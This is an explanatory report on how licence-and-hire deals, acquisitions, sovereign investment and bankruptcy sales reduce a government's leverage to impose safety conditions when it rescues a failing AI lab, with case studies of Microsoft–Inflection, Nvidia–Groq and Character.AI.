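# Alternatives to public rescue for failing AI labs, and their effect on government leverage

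## How a rescue gives a government leverage, and how an alternative reduces it

An AI lab is a company that develops AI models. Many labs spend more than they earn and rely on investors for the difference. If the investors stop paying, a lab may become distressed, meaning that it cannot fund its operations or debts on its present course. It can then ask a government for a public rescue, meaning money, guarantees or government ownership that keeps the company from failing. In return, the government can ask for safety conditions, such as outside testing of the models, incident reports, limits on training, or protection of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with a copy run it). The government's leverage is the most demanding set of conditions it can get the company to accept in return for something the company needs.

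A distressed lab usually has alternatives to a government rescue, and how good they are affects what the government can ask for in return. As of late 2026, no government is known to have rescued an AI lab, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from private deals, one AI company's bankruptcy, and older rescues and court sales in other industries.

### What a failing lab has, and who decides its fate

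When the chatbot company Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it put its assets and its liabilities each at between $50 million and $100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. It had more than 21 million US accounts, and it faced lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had harmed their children, as well as investigations in several countries. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, which it blamed on legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent, as CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reported.

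The offers for these things varied widely. Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* reports that Disney agreed to pay up to $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, and to hire at least 60 employees at a combined cost of about $60 million a year. The first bidder for the platform and its accounts offered $10 million in cash. The staff would cost about twice as much in one year as the other two offers combined. They are also the only item on the list that a company doesn't own and can't stop from leaving.

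Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run models, may be an asset or a burden. A lab that owns its chips can sell them or borrow against them, while one that rents has a monthly bill and perhaps a long contract that a buyer would like to take over. Model weights are unusual property because the lab can license a copy to one company and still sell them to another.

Several groups influence what happens to a failing lab, and their interests differ. The board has the formal power to start a merger or a bankruptcy filing in an American company, though a merger normally needs a shareholder vote as well. Founders and senior researchers can resign, and a rival will probably pay them well, so they may have very good options even when the company has only bad ones. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which pay out before employees' shares in a sale and often carry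 a veto over it. An investor who would recover their money in a modest sale has little reason to hold out for a rescue that dilutes them. Secured lenders have a claim on particular assets, such as chips. They can seize those assets after a default, or bid their debt in place of cash at a bankruptcy auction. If a quick sale would repay the loan, the lender has no financial reason to care where the model weights end up.

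So "the lab's best alternative" is a simplification. In practice, the government's leverage depends on the best alternative available to whoever can block a rescue or make it worthless by leaving.

### The five routes, and the approvals they need

The alternatives to a public rescue come in five main forms:

- In a licence-and-hire deal, or reverse acquihire, a larger company pays to license the lab's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company, which leaves behind a remaining company with the debts, users and lawsuits.
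- In an acquisition, a buyer takes over the whole company, liabilities included.
- A sovereign investor, which is a fund or company that a state owns or controls, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX or the Qatar Investment Authority, puts in new money and the lab carries on.
- In a court sale, the lab files under Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells assets under court supervision, and a buyer usually gets the assets free of earlier claims on them (a Section 363 sale).
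- In a wind-down, the lab stops operating and disposes of what it owns.

Governments still have some power over most of these alternatives. Merger review allows a competition authority to examine a takeover, block it or attach conditions to it. In the United States, companies planning a deal above a certain size must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, normally for 30 days. Officials can demand more documents, which can add months, and can sue to stop the deal. The legal test is whether the deal may substantially lessen competition. Officials can therefore press a buyer to sell a division or license a product to rivals, but they have no obvious ground for demanding outside tests of a model. The companies can also argue that the target would have failed anyway, so blocking the sale would not preserve a competitor. A licence-and-hire deal may avoid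 review altogether, because a non-exclusive licence and a set of job offers generally don't trigger the US duty to notify, although officials can still investigate a deal that nobody notified.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign investments for national security risk. It covers foreign takeovers and, since a 2018 law, some minority stakes in companies with critical technology or sensitive personal data. It has no authority over a purely American buyer. Only the president can prohibit a deal, but more often the committee negotiates an agreement that reduces the risk, for instance by keeping the investor away from source code or requiring a government-approved security officer. These terms come much closer to safety conditions, because protecting model weights depends largely on controlling who can access them.

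A bankruptcy judge has to approve any sale of a company's main assets and can refuse. The judge mainly considers whether the sale serves the creditors, so public aims tend to enter through objections from regulators and state attorneys general. These objections can work without any offer of money, as they did after the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025. More than two dozen states sued to halt the sale of its customers' DNA data, and a privacy ombudsman said that customers should give separate consent first. Ruwitch (2025) reports in *The legal battle over the fate of 23andMe's DNA data* that the company then reopened the auction, and the new winner was a nonprofit that promised to keep the existing privacy safeguards.

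### The bargaining model

Let a rescue be worth R to the lab before any conditions. The lab's outside option, which is what it gets if it leaves the talks and takes its best alternative, is worth A. The safety conditions cost the lab c. The lab accepts the rescue only if

R − c ≥ A

and so a government that makes one final offer can impose conditions costing at most R − A.

Suppose R is 10. If the only alternative is a wind-down that returns 2, the government can impose conditions costing up to 8, which leaves room for heavy demands such as a cap on training. If a larger company offers a licence-and-hire deal worth 7, the ceiling drops to 3. If a sovereign investor offers terms worth 10, the ceiling is zero, and the government can't get anything the lab wouldn't have done for nothing. The rescue is equally generous in all three cases. Having a private offer lowers the ceiling even if the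 lab doesn't take it.

The quantity c measures a demand's cost to the lab, which may be quite different from its benefit to the public. Incident reports cost a lab little to write and may be very useful to a regulator, so a government could still get them even under a ceiling of 3. Limits on training are probably the most expensive demand a government could make of a company whose business is training models, so they would be among the first that a lab with a good alternative could refuse.

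The assumption of one final offer favours the government. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein leave such models out of their survey, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), because they give all the bargaining power to whoever makes the offers. They also share the economist Thomas Schelling's doubt that bargainers can often commit themselves to a final offer. The other side can treat "this is our last offer" as bluster unless carrying out the threat would be in the threatener's interest. R − A is therefore best read as an upper limit.

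### What changes under other bargaining rules

Suppose a deal produces a total gain of 10, which the lab and the government must share, and the government takes its share as conditions. The effect of an alternative on the split depends on which of two well-known rules applies.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers will settle where the product of their gains is largest, with each side's gain measured against what it would get without an agreement. If the lab and the government are dividing 10, and the lab's alternative is worth 3 and the government's is worth nothing, the lab's share x maximises (x − 3)(10 − x). The lab gets 6.5 and the government gets 3.5. This is the same as giving each side the value of its alternative and splitting the remaining 7 equally. Under this rule, any improvement in the lab's alternative reduces the government's share.

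The outside option principle rests on a more detailed model of the talks, in which the two sides take turns making offers and both lose from delay. If they are equally patient and the gaps between offers are short, they split the 10 equally. An alternative worth 3 to the lab doesn't change that split. The lab would get 3 by leaving and 5 by staying, so the government has no reason to believe a threat to leave. If the alternative is worth 7, the lab would leave rather than accept 5, so the government has to offer it 7 and keeps 3.

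The table gives the shares as lab to government, with a final offer by the government alongside for comparison.

| Alternative worth to lab / government | Government's final offer | Nash | Outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 0 to 10 | 5 to 5 | 5 to 5 |
| 3 / 0 | 3 to 7 | 6.5 to 3.5 | 5 to 5 |
| 7 / 0 | 7 to 3 | 8.5 to 1.5 | 7 to 3 |
| 3 / 2 | 3 to 7 | 5.5 to 4.5 | 5 to 5 |

In the last row, the private buyer is the lab's alternative but also helps the government if the talks fail, because it keeps services running without public money. If that is worth 2 to the government, 5 remains to be divided after both fallbacks, and Nash's rule gives the lab 5.5 and the government 4.5. The government gets less than it would with no buyer (5), but more than it would if the buyer helped only the lab (3.5).

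There is some experimental support for the outside option principle. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared its prediction with the usual practice of putting outside options into Nash's formula, and reported that the principle predicted well by comparison. The theory is less definite than the table, however. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller facing two buyers, one who values the good at h and one who values it at less, l. The principle predicts a price of max(h/2, l), so if h is 10, the price is 5 when l is 3 and 7 when l is 7. They get this price when the players' strategies ignore the history of the talks. When strategies can depend on that history, any price from h/2 to h is possible, and so are costly delays. *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* shows that there can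 also be several outcomes when only one side has an outside option, including one close to what the parties would get if that side left.

Which rule fits a distressed lab depends on how the talks would end. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) distinguish two reasons for reaching agreement, impatience and the risk that negotiations will break down. The survey by Binmore and colleagues explains that the fallback in Nash's formula should therefore reflect what each side gets during a deadlock or after an accidental breakdown. An alternative that a bargainer has to choose to take matters only if it is better than what the bargainer would get by staying in the talks.

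Failing companies face both situations. Suppose a lender could call in its loan on any day, forcing the lab to sell immediately to a waiting buyer. The lab would then get the buyer's offer if its talks with the government collapsed, so an offer of 3 strengthens its position even though it would never have chosen to accept it. If nobody can force a sale, the lab's threat to take the same offer is weak.

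The more impatient the lab is relative to the government, the smaller its share of the gain. In the alternating-offers model, when gaps between offers are short and the gain can be divided, the lab's share is r₂/(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ is the rate at which the lab discounts the future and r₂ is the government's rate. A lab that is three times as impatient as the government gets a quarter, or 2.5 out of 10. An alternative worth 3 now raises the lab's share to 3, because it is better than 2.5. A company losing millions of dollars a month is likely to be the more impatient party, so a private offer probably starts to reduce the government's leverage well below the halfway mark in the standard example.

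### What the formula leaves out

R − A does not account for time. A government may need weeks to agree on a rescue, and longer if a legislature has to vote, while a board can approve a licence in an evening. Officials may not learn that a lab is in trouble until it has signed a deal. Even court proceedings, which are fairly public, can be quick and partly opaque. The first bidder for Character.AI's platform was a company formed on 13 November 2026, and Character.AI chose it the next day, according to IBTimes UK. Character.AI then asked the court for permission to keep the backer's identity confidential, Legal Reader reports.

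A lab's assets can also leave before bargaining begins. CNA reports that Character.AI's managers were worried by late summer about losing employees, and that in September Disney hired most of them while letting them keep the service running through the sale. The bankruptcy filing came in October. In the model, departures like these lower R as well as A. Suppose a rescue worth 10 to an intact lab is worth only 4 once the researchers have gone, and the wind-down value falls from 2 to 1. The government's ceiling drops from 8 to 3, even though no rival bid for the company has appeared. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes putting researchers on civil-service pay and letting anyone who objects go elsewhere. This proposal has the same problem if the remaining private labs can still pay much more, because the state may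 end up owning a lab that its best people have left.

After a private deal, the government also has to bargain with the buyer instead of the lab. A distressed lab needs help and a profitable buyer usually doesn't, so the government may lose its chance to offer help in exchange for commitments. The lab's existing promises may not carry over to the buyer either. In the Character.AI case, the state attorneys general warned that the proposed contract did not oblige the buyer to honour the company's privacy commitments, IBTimes UK reported. However, a buyer may depend on the government in ways the lab never did, through contracts or pending approvals.

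The government can impose more burdensome rescue conditions if the lab's alternative also needs official approval. If officials can attach conditions to that approval that reduce the alternative's value to the lab from A to A − k, the ceiling on the rescue conditions rises from R − A to R − A + k. With R at 10, A at 7 and k at 2, the ceiling rises from 3 to 5. Turning to a foreign state's fund may trigger a CFIUS review, and a sale to a rival may trigger merger review. But k depends on the law, which mostly ties each kind of approval to a particular harm. A competition authority, for example, can't openly hold up a merger because the lab refused some safety tests.

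### Could the government have refused?

All of this assumes that the government can refuse a rescue. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for cases where a firm expects someone to cover its losses, as state-owned firms in socialist economies often did. In *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003) also apply the idea to market economies and compare it with other dynamic commitment problems, in which someone later has reason to abandon a policy they wanted to promise in advance. A government may sincerely intend to let failing labs close, but when a lab is about to do so and hospitals and ministries run on its models, a rescue may seem less harmful than a refusal. Managers who foresee this have little reason to accept burdensome conditions, because they expect the government to pay anyway.

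Suppose there is no buyer, and a chaotic closure would leave the lab with nothing and the government with a loss of 6. The fallbacks are then 0 and −6. Nash's rule adds half of the remaining 16 to each, which gives the lab 8 and the government 2. If a private buyer appears, the fallbacks become 3 and 2, as in the table, and the government's share rises to 4.5. Its leverage has more than doubled because it would now lose much less if the talks failed. On these numbers, the buyer helps the government whenever a collapse without one would have caused it a loss of more than 1.

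So alternatives weaken only those governments that could have tolerated the failure, and writers on AI companies disagree about whether the United States could. Schneier and Sanders call the leading labs "too valuable to let die", and officials who believed that would bargain badly. They might still wipe out the shareholders through nationalisation, but the state would have committed itself to taking the company on. The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* argues instead that AI companies are not like banks and that their collapse would not spread through the economy in a comparable way. If that is right, the government can credibly threaten to refuse a rescue, and the ceiling of R − A is meaningful. Trump administration officials ruled out a federal backstop in November 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*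 (2025) reported, but ruling out a rescue is easy when no company is failing.

The 2008 financial rescues give the objection some support. The Open Markets Institute describes their terms as extremely favourable to the distressed companies, as one would expect when a government fears collapse more than the firms fear conditions on the aid. A rescue can also make another one more likely. Quartz describes a critic's worry that a government with a financial stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would have a strong incentive to rescue them, and to regulate their safety less strictly before then. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) opposes rescuing AI firms, but says that any relief should come with "commensurate public benefits", such as public equity stakes. To get those benefits, a government must be prepared to refuse relief if the firms reject its terms.

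Whether the government can walk away probably depends on how many companies are failing at once. If one lab runs out of money in a healthy market, larger companies will bid for its staff and technology, so A is high and the government can't demand much, but it can refuse a rescue without much harm. Ramzanali describes a crash in which the big cloud companies find it harder to borrow, cut research spending and halt construction. Those companies are the most likely buyers of a failing lab. A would then fall close to the wind-down value for every lab at once, and R − A would be largest when a threat to refuse a rescue was least credible.

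## Microsoft and Inflection, 2024: hiring the staff and licensing the models

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in California in March 2022. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, which became Google's main AI lab, and Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn. In May 2023 Inflection released Pi, a free chatbot meant to be a sympathetic companion. In June it raised $1.3 billion in cash and cloud credits from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia, at a valuation of about $4 billion. Nine months later, Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff.

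It is hard to say whether Inflection was a distressed lab by then, but it may have been heading for distress without having reached it. The fullest public account comes from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigated the deal but withheld most of the sums and headcounts. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK visits to chatbots, and Inflection, unlike many of its rivals, had been unable to increase its user numbers much or sustain them. It was also building what it called one of the largest computing clusters in the world, though Pi was free to use. But nobody argued to the CMA that Inflection would have closed without the deal, so the CMA compared the deal with a future in which Inflection kept competing as before. Inflection isn't known to have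 asked any government for help.

### How the deal worked

Microsoft and Inflection had a letter of intent by 1 March 2024. Inflection released its newest model, Inflection-2.5, on 7 March. Microsoft's board papers on the deal are dated 12 March, and Microsoft announced the hires on 19 March. The CMA lists five main parts:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees. It hired most of the 70, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds* (2024). Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan became its chief scientist.
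- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property as it stood on that date. Inflection still owned the property and could license it to others.
- Inflection and its shareholders, in return for a separate payment, waived any claims against Microsoft for recruiting the staff.
- Microsoft enlarged a credit line that it had already given Inflection, and lifted restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money.
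- Some of the people who had moved to Microsoft would keep giving Inflection engineering help for a transition period.

The waiver had to come first because Microsoft made the job offers conditional on it. A company that hires away a competitor's whole team can expect lawsuits from the competitor or its shareholders. Microsoft told the CMA that it needed the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without infringing Inflection's rights.

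ITPro's *Microsoft swerves anti-trust probe over Inflection AI 'arrangements'* puts the deal's reported value at around $650 million, or more than $9 million for each of the 70 employees. Press reports from March 2024 attributed about $620 million of it to the licence and $30 million to the waiver, though no authority has published the split. Microsoft already had its own chatbot and access to OpenAI's models, so the large licence fee makes more sense as a way of paying Inflection's owners than as the price of software. American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* explains that the licence fee in these deals often pays off the start-up's investors.

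Reports at the time said Inflection's early investors would get back about 1.5 times their money and later ones about 1.1 times. These figures are hard to reconcile with the $650 million payment, which was less than half of the roughly $1.5 billion Inflection had raised. Perhaps the multiples applied only to cash, and Inflection also used some of its remaining funds. If the reports were right, Inflection's investors had little to gain from holding out for a rescue.

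It isn't clear how freely Inflection made the decision. Hoffman sat on the boards of both companies and was a partner at Greylock, one of Inflection's investors. The CMA heard that Inflection had considered selling AI to businesses instead of consumers, that Suleyman wanted something else (the published text omits what), and that the company then decided the deal was right. So Suleyman's own plans seem to have led to the company's change of strategy.

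The remaining company got a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement. It kept Pi and the rights to its models. It turned to business customers, offering Inflection-2.5 through licensing partnerships and on Microsoft's cloud. In August 2024 it announced limits on free users' messages to Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips, and said users would be able to export their data. It was legally independent but relied on Microsoft for credit, technical help and part of its distribution.

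Within five months, Amazon had copied the structure in its deal with Adept, and Google in its deal with Character.AI. Fridman (2026) describes Amazon, Google and Meta all using it to absorb the parts of AI start-ups that made them competitive. Google's deal with Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, shows how quickly the structure can replace an ordinary acquisition. In July 2025 OpenAI's agreement to buy Windsurf lapsed, and Google immediately announced that it was hiring the chief executive and some of the researchers, with a licence reportedly costing $2.4 billion. A few days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the remaining company, including its product, customers and most of its staff, so a government that wanted to intervene would have had one weekend to do so.

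### Why Microsoft filed nothing

The Hart–Scott–Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to notify the US government of large deals. The threshold in 2024 was $119.5 million, and Microsoft's payment was several times larger. But the duty applies only to acquisitions of assets, voting shares, or controlling stakes in entities that aren't corporations, as WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) explains, and Microsoft bought no shares. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has generally treated an exclusive licence as an asset purchase, because the owner gives up the right to use the property or license it to anyone else. It has not generally treated a non-exclusive licence that way. An employment contract is with the worker, and on the traditional view the worker's old employer sells nothing. None of the contracts needed a filing when considered separately.

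Rule 801.90 tells the authorities to judge the substance of the deal, rather than look at the hiring and the licensing separately, and to disregard any device that companies use to avoid notification. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) discusses the rule in connection with Nvidia and the chip company Groq. Proving that purpose is difficult, because a buyer can nearly always give a commercial reason for leaving behind a struggling company's debts and lawsuits. Microsoft told the CMA that buying Inflection outright was not an option because it didn't want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The CMA thought that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent" and that some of them pointed to additional motives, which it did not publish.

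In June 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the FTC was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review. The FTC has not announced a complaint, a settlement or a decision to close the inquiry. Later that year the agency opened a wider antitrust investigation of Microsoft, and it is unclear whether the Inflection question became part of that investigation.

### The European reviews

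UK law doesn't require companies to notify mergers, and the CMA's monitoring staff identified the Inflection deal. According to the timetable in *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024), the CMA invited comments from 24 April, began its formal review on 16 July, and cleared the deal on 4 September. By then Inflection's former staff had been at Microsoft for more than five months.

The CMA first had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which UK law defines as the activities of a business or part of them. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", because employees had individually chosen to resign and accept its offers, no minimum number had to accept, and Inflection still controlled its products. The leading precedent concerned SeaFrance, a French ferry operator that went into liquidation. Eurotunnel bought its ships, and many of the old crew returned to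 work on them. The UK Supreme Court held in 2015 that the competition authority could treat this as the acquisition of an enterprise. The test is whether the buyer got more than it could have obtained by buying equipment and hiring people on the open market.

Applying this test, the CMA decided that Microsoft had got more, because it had hired a team with established projects, shared know-how and ways of working that could immediately continue Inflection's plans for consumer products. Models become outdated quickly without the people who develop them, so the CMA regarded the team as the core of the business and said that hiring such a team could count as a merger even without a licence. This is probably the most important legal result of the case, because a hirer can't escape UK review just by not buying shares.

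A second condition was that the companies together supply at least 25% of some product in the UK and that the deal increases their share. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's and measured share by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. On the data it had, the combined share was 60–70%, including 0–5% from Inflection. Microsoft's size therefore gave the CMA jurisdiction, but the deal was easy to clear because Inflection was small. Competitors didn't regard Pi's emotional intelligence as a serious threat, and they could easily copy its features if consumers came to value them. The CMA saw no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition, so it had no basis for negotiating conditions.

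This problem is likely to recur with distressed labs. A lab that is losing users and can't pay for its next model is usually a weak competitor, so its disappearance does little damage to competition and the authority has little reason to object. But the lab's models may still be dangerous, or someone may still need to secure its weights.

The European Commission lost the chance to review the deal for a different reason. Seven member states had asked it to do so under Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation. On 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and GRAIL, that a state can't refer a deal it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their requests, as the European Commission (2024) announced two weeks later. ACM, the Dutch competition authority, had been concerned that Microsoft was eliminating an innovative new entrant,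 but the deal fell below the Dutch thresholds. According to XM's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*, the Commission still regarded the deal as a merger in substance because it caused a structural change in the market.

Germany's cartel office, the Bundeskartellamt, then considered the case. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*, it had until recently doubted that it could use merger control against direct hiring. In *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), the office concluded that hiring almost all of Inflection's staff and obtaining rights to its key technology amounted to a de facto takeover. German law allows review of deals worth more than €400 million even when the target has little revenue, and this deal was large enough. But the target must also have substantial operations in Germany, and Pi had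 too few German users, so the office dropped the case in November 2024.

The UK, EU and German authorities all concluded that the deal was in substance a merger, but none of them obtained any conditions. Their legal reasoning gave them no bargaining power in this case, but it could matter later, because a similar deal for a lab with more users might give them jurisdiction and raise a real competition problem.

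### Are employees assets?

Section 7 of the Clayton Act lets the FTC and the Justice Department challenge a deal even if the companies did not notify them of it. The section covers the acquisition of "any part of the assets" of a company if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially or tend to create a monopoly (Torys, 2026). A licence-and-hire deal could therefore be illegal if a team of employees is an asset.

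The wording is broad, and a federal court in New York read "acquire" and "assets" broadly in a 1960 case about film licences. Fridman argues that the authorities can treat these deals as asset acquisitions for notification purposes too, based on how they treat intangible assets in divestiture orders. When the FTC makes a merging company sell part of its business, it often requires the company to help the buyer hire the relevant staff and to supply the necessary licences, because it doesn't expect the business to compete without them. It would then be strange to say that a company which obtains the same staff and licences voluntarily has acquired no assets.

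An employer may have legal claims against a company that recruits its staff, for instance under a non-solicitation agreement. Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive such claims. One could also argue that this payment bought the right to hire the whole team at once without a lawsuit, and that this right came from the company and its owners rather than from the workers.

FTC officials have moved towards this view. The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, pointed out that the HSR Act applies where a company acquires "assets or stock" (Mintz, *AI Acquihires Under Fire*, 2026). On 19 March 2026 a senior member of the FTC's antitrust staff said that the deals clearly amount to acquisitions of assets (Koenig, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, 2026). A week later the head of its antitrust work said that they seem designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC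 Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). But these statements don't bind the courts, and no US court has yet decided whether hiring a start-up's team in this way is an acquisition of assets.

The main objection to treating hiring as an acquisition is that workers can leave. A company that buys a factory owns it, but Microsoft's new engineers could resign the following month, and California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. The authorities would also need to say how much hiring counts. A company that hires five of a rival's 70 engineers presumably hasn't acquired part of the rival, but it's not obvious whether hiring 35 would count. The British test depends on whether the business activity continues at the new employer, which requires judgement and may be hard to determine before a deal closes. The test also comes from a statute about enterprises,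 and an American court may not accept it as an interpretation of "assets".

Even if staff are assets, the government still has to show harm to competition. *Acquihires and Antitrust*, from ICLE, a research centre often sceptical of antitrust intervention, says that suspicion of efforts to get around the rules makes sense in general but is misplaced for licence-and-hire deals. A speaker with FTC experience also expected section 7 to be hard to apply, according to Cornerstone Research's *Acquihires and Labor Markets*. He thought the better theories under the government's merger guidelines were that a deal eliminates a potential entrant, limits rivals' access to something they need, or entrenches a dominant company.

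The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) has published an article that answers part of this objection. Section 7 covers what a deal may do in future, so a start-up with a tiny market share could matter because of what it might have become. Pittock goes further in the online journal ProMarket, criticising antitrust law for treating labour as one input among many and hiring as a harmless purchase from a supplier. Her criticism seems strongest where only a few hundred people in the world can do the work, since hiring the team then removes people whom competitors can't easily replace. It is weaker for a lab that investors had stopped supporting, because its engineers would probably have left anyway, some of them for the same employer.

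### Nvidia and Groq

The current test involves a healthy company, Groq, which made chips for running AI models and was valued at $6.9 billion in a September 2025 funding round. In December, Nvidia announced that it would license Groq's technology and hire its chief executive and other key staff. Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* describes a $17 billion licence fee and a separate $3 billion pool of Nvidia shares for the engineers who moved. The licence was again non-exclusive, and the companies apparently made no HSR filing.

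Nvidia's accounts support the argument that this was an acquisition. Of the $16.9 billion it recorded, Nvidia assigned $2.5 billion to the technology and $14.4 billion, about 85%, to goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology. Under US accounting rules, goodwill arises only when a company acquires a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as the acquisition of a business while publicly describing it as a licence. The accounting definition doesn't settle what "assets" means in the Clayton Act, and Nvidia also stated that it had bought no shares, existing products or customer contracts. But given how much of the value it recorded as goodwill, Nvidia would find it difficult to argue that the workforce was incidental.

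The Justice Department began investigating shortly after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*, which cites two people with knowledge of the inquiry. The two people said the department might fine Nvidia, would probably not undo the deal, and might find no wrongdoing. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* relayed the news on 9 September 2026. No outcome was known by early October.

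The reported question is whether Nvidia tried to avoid scrutiny, which concerns the duty to notify, so a case that ends in a fine might leave the section 7 argument unresolved. The fine would probably be small. The maximum penalty for failing to notify is a little over $50,000 a day, so a full year's penalty would be less than $20 million, or about 0.1% of the licence fee. A company that expected nothing worse would have little reason to file. A court order to unwind the deal would be a much more serious threat, but it's unclear what such an order could do. A judge could cancel the licence or make Nvidia release the engineers from contractual restrictions, but could hardly order them to return to Groq.

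Some of the pressure is coming from Groq's own shareholders. *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* (Rutz, 2026) reports that two former engineers have sued Groq's former directors and chief executive in Delaware, claiming that the board handed over the technology and workforce without a shareholder vote or a process aimed at getting the best price. Groq calls the suit meritless, and the plaintiffs concede that no Delaware court has directly decided the question. If they win, boards may have to hold a vote before agreeing to such deals, which would slow the deals down and make them more visible. But the vote would protect shareholders, who want a higher price and would have no particular reason to ask for safety conditions.

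Groq has survived. In August 2026 it was raising $350 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, with Nvidia planning to take part, and it runs 13 data centres. But it has reportedly stopped designing chips and now plans to install Nvidia equipment that uses the technology Groq licensed to Nvidia. A critic worried about competition could point out that Groq is now an Nvidia customer and no longer an independent chip designer. Groq's survival therefore doesn't show that the deal left competition intact.

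### What a successful review could require

If the FTC had required Microsoft to file in March 2024, the usual 30-day wait would have been longer than the 18 days between the letter of intent and the announcement, which would have given the government some notice. At Character.AI's 2026 rate of loss, a distressed lab would lose about $50 million during a six-month investigation, and its best engineers might leave before it ended. In the bargaining model, the delay lowers the value of the lab's alternative and raises the limit on what a government could demand for a rescue.

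Officials couldn't easily use that to impose safety conditions on the deal, because merger remedies have to address harm to competition. Some remedies could even make the safety problem worse. If the FTC or the CMA had made Microsoft let other companies use Inflection's models, for instance, there might have been more copies of the weights to protect. Other laws come closer to addressing safety. The UK's National Security and Investment Act 2021, for example, lets ministers examine some purchases of technology as well as of companies, and impose conditions to protect national security. Those conditions could limit who has access to model weights, if the technology has a sufficient connection to the UK.

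Microsoft may be easier to hold to safety duties than Inflection was. It sells to governments, needs approval for future acquisitions, and has far more to lose from a public failure. It can also comply at lower cost because it already employs security and testing staff. Some newer laws also depend on company size. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, places its heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In 2024, Inflection's revenue was almost certainly below that threshold, and Microsoft's was far above it.

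The companies' voluntary commitments give a little evidence on this point. In July 2023, both companies signed the White House's AI safety commitments, which included outside testing and protection of unreleased model weights. In May 2024, two months after the deal, both committed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. Microsoft published one in February 2025. Inflection isn't known to have done so, although it may have stopped developing models advanced enough to need one. The staff had moved to a company whose written commitments were at least as strong as Inflection's and which was better able to keep them.

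How much this matters depends on whether the government uses its position. Nvidia deals with the US government on many matters, including export controls on its chips. The Justice Department has asked about its purchase of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*, and has examined its purchase of SchedMD, whose software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia has said it will keep supporting other companies' chips on Hugging Face, a commitment about competition, as one would expect from a merger inquiry. Nvidia's chief executive also has a close relationship with President Trump, The Indian Express reports, so the company's dealings with the government may give it influence as well as expose it to pressure.

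A government can also lose track of what a team is building. While Inflection was independent, anyone could see which models its team had released. At Microsoft, the same team contributes to Copilot alongside many others, and a regulator would need information from Microsoft to identify the team's work. Inflection also kept its models after losing most of the people who understood them, and a duty that applies to the team at its new employer would not secure those models' weights.

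## Character.AI, 2024 to 2026: two buyers take the staff and leave the company

Character.AI made two licence-and-hire deals, with Google in 2024 and with Disney in 2026. Between the deals, families and state officials sued the company over harm to children. Inflection isn't known to have faced similar lawsuits, so Character.AI is better evidence of what happens to a company's legal liabilities when its staff and technology go elsewhere.

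Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. They had been engineers at Google, where they worked on LaMDA, a conversational model that Google decided not to release. Their product let people create and talk to chatbots modelled on fictional characters or celebrities. The company reached a $1 billion valuation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

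### Google takes the founders

In August 2024, Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired both of its founders. According to press reports at the time, it also hired about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees. One of the founders, Noam Shazeer, now helps lead the development of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

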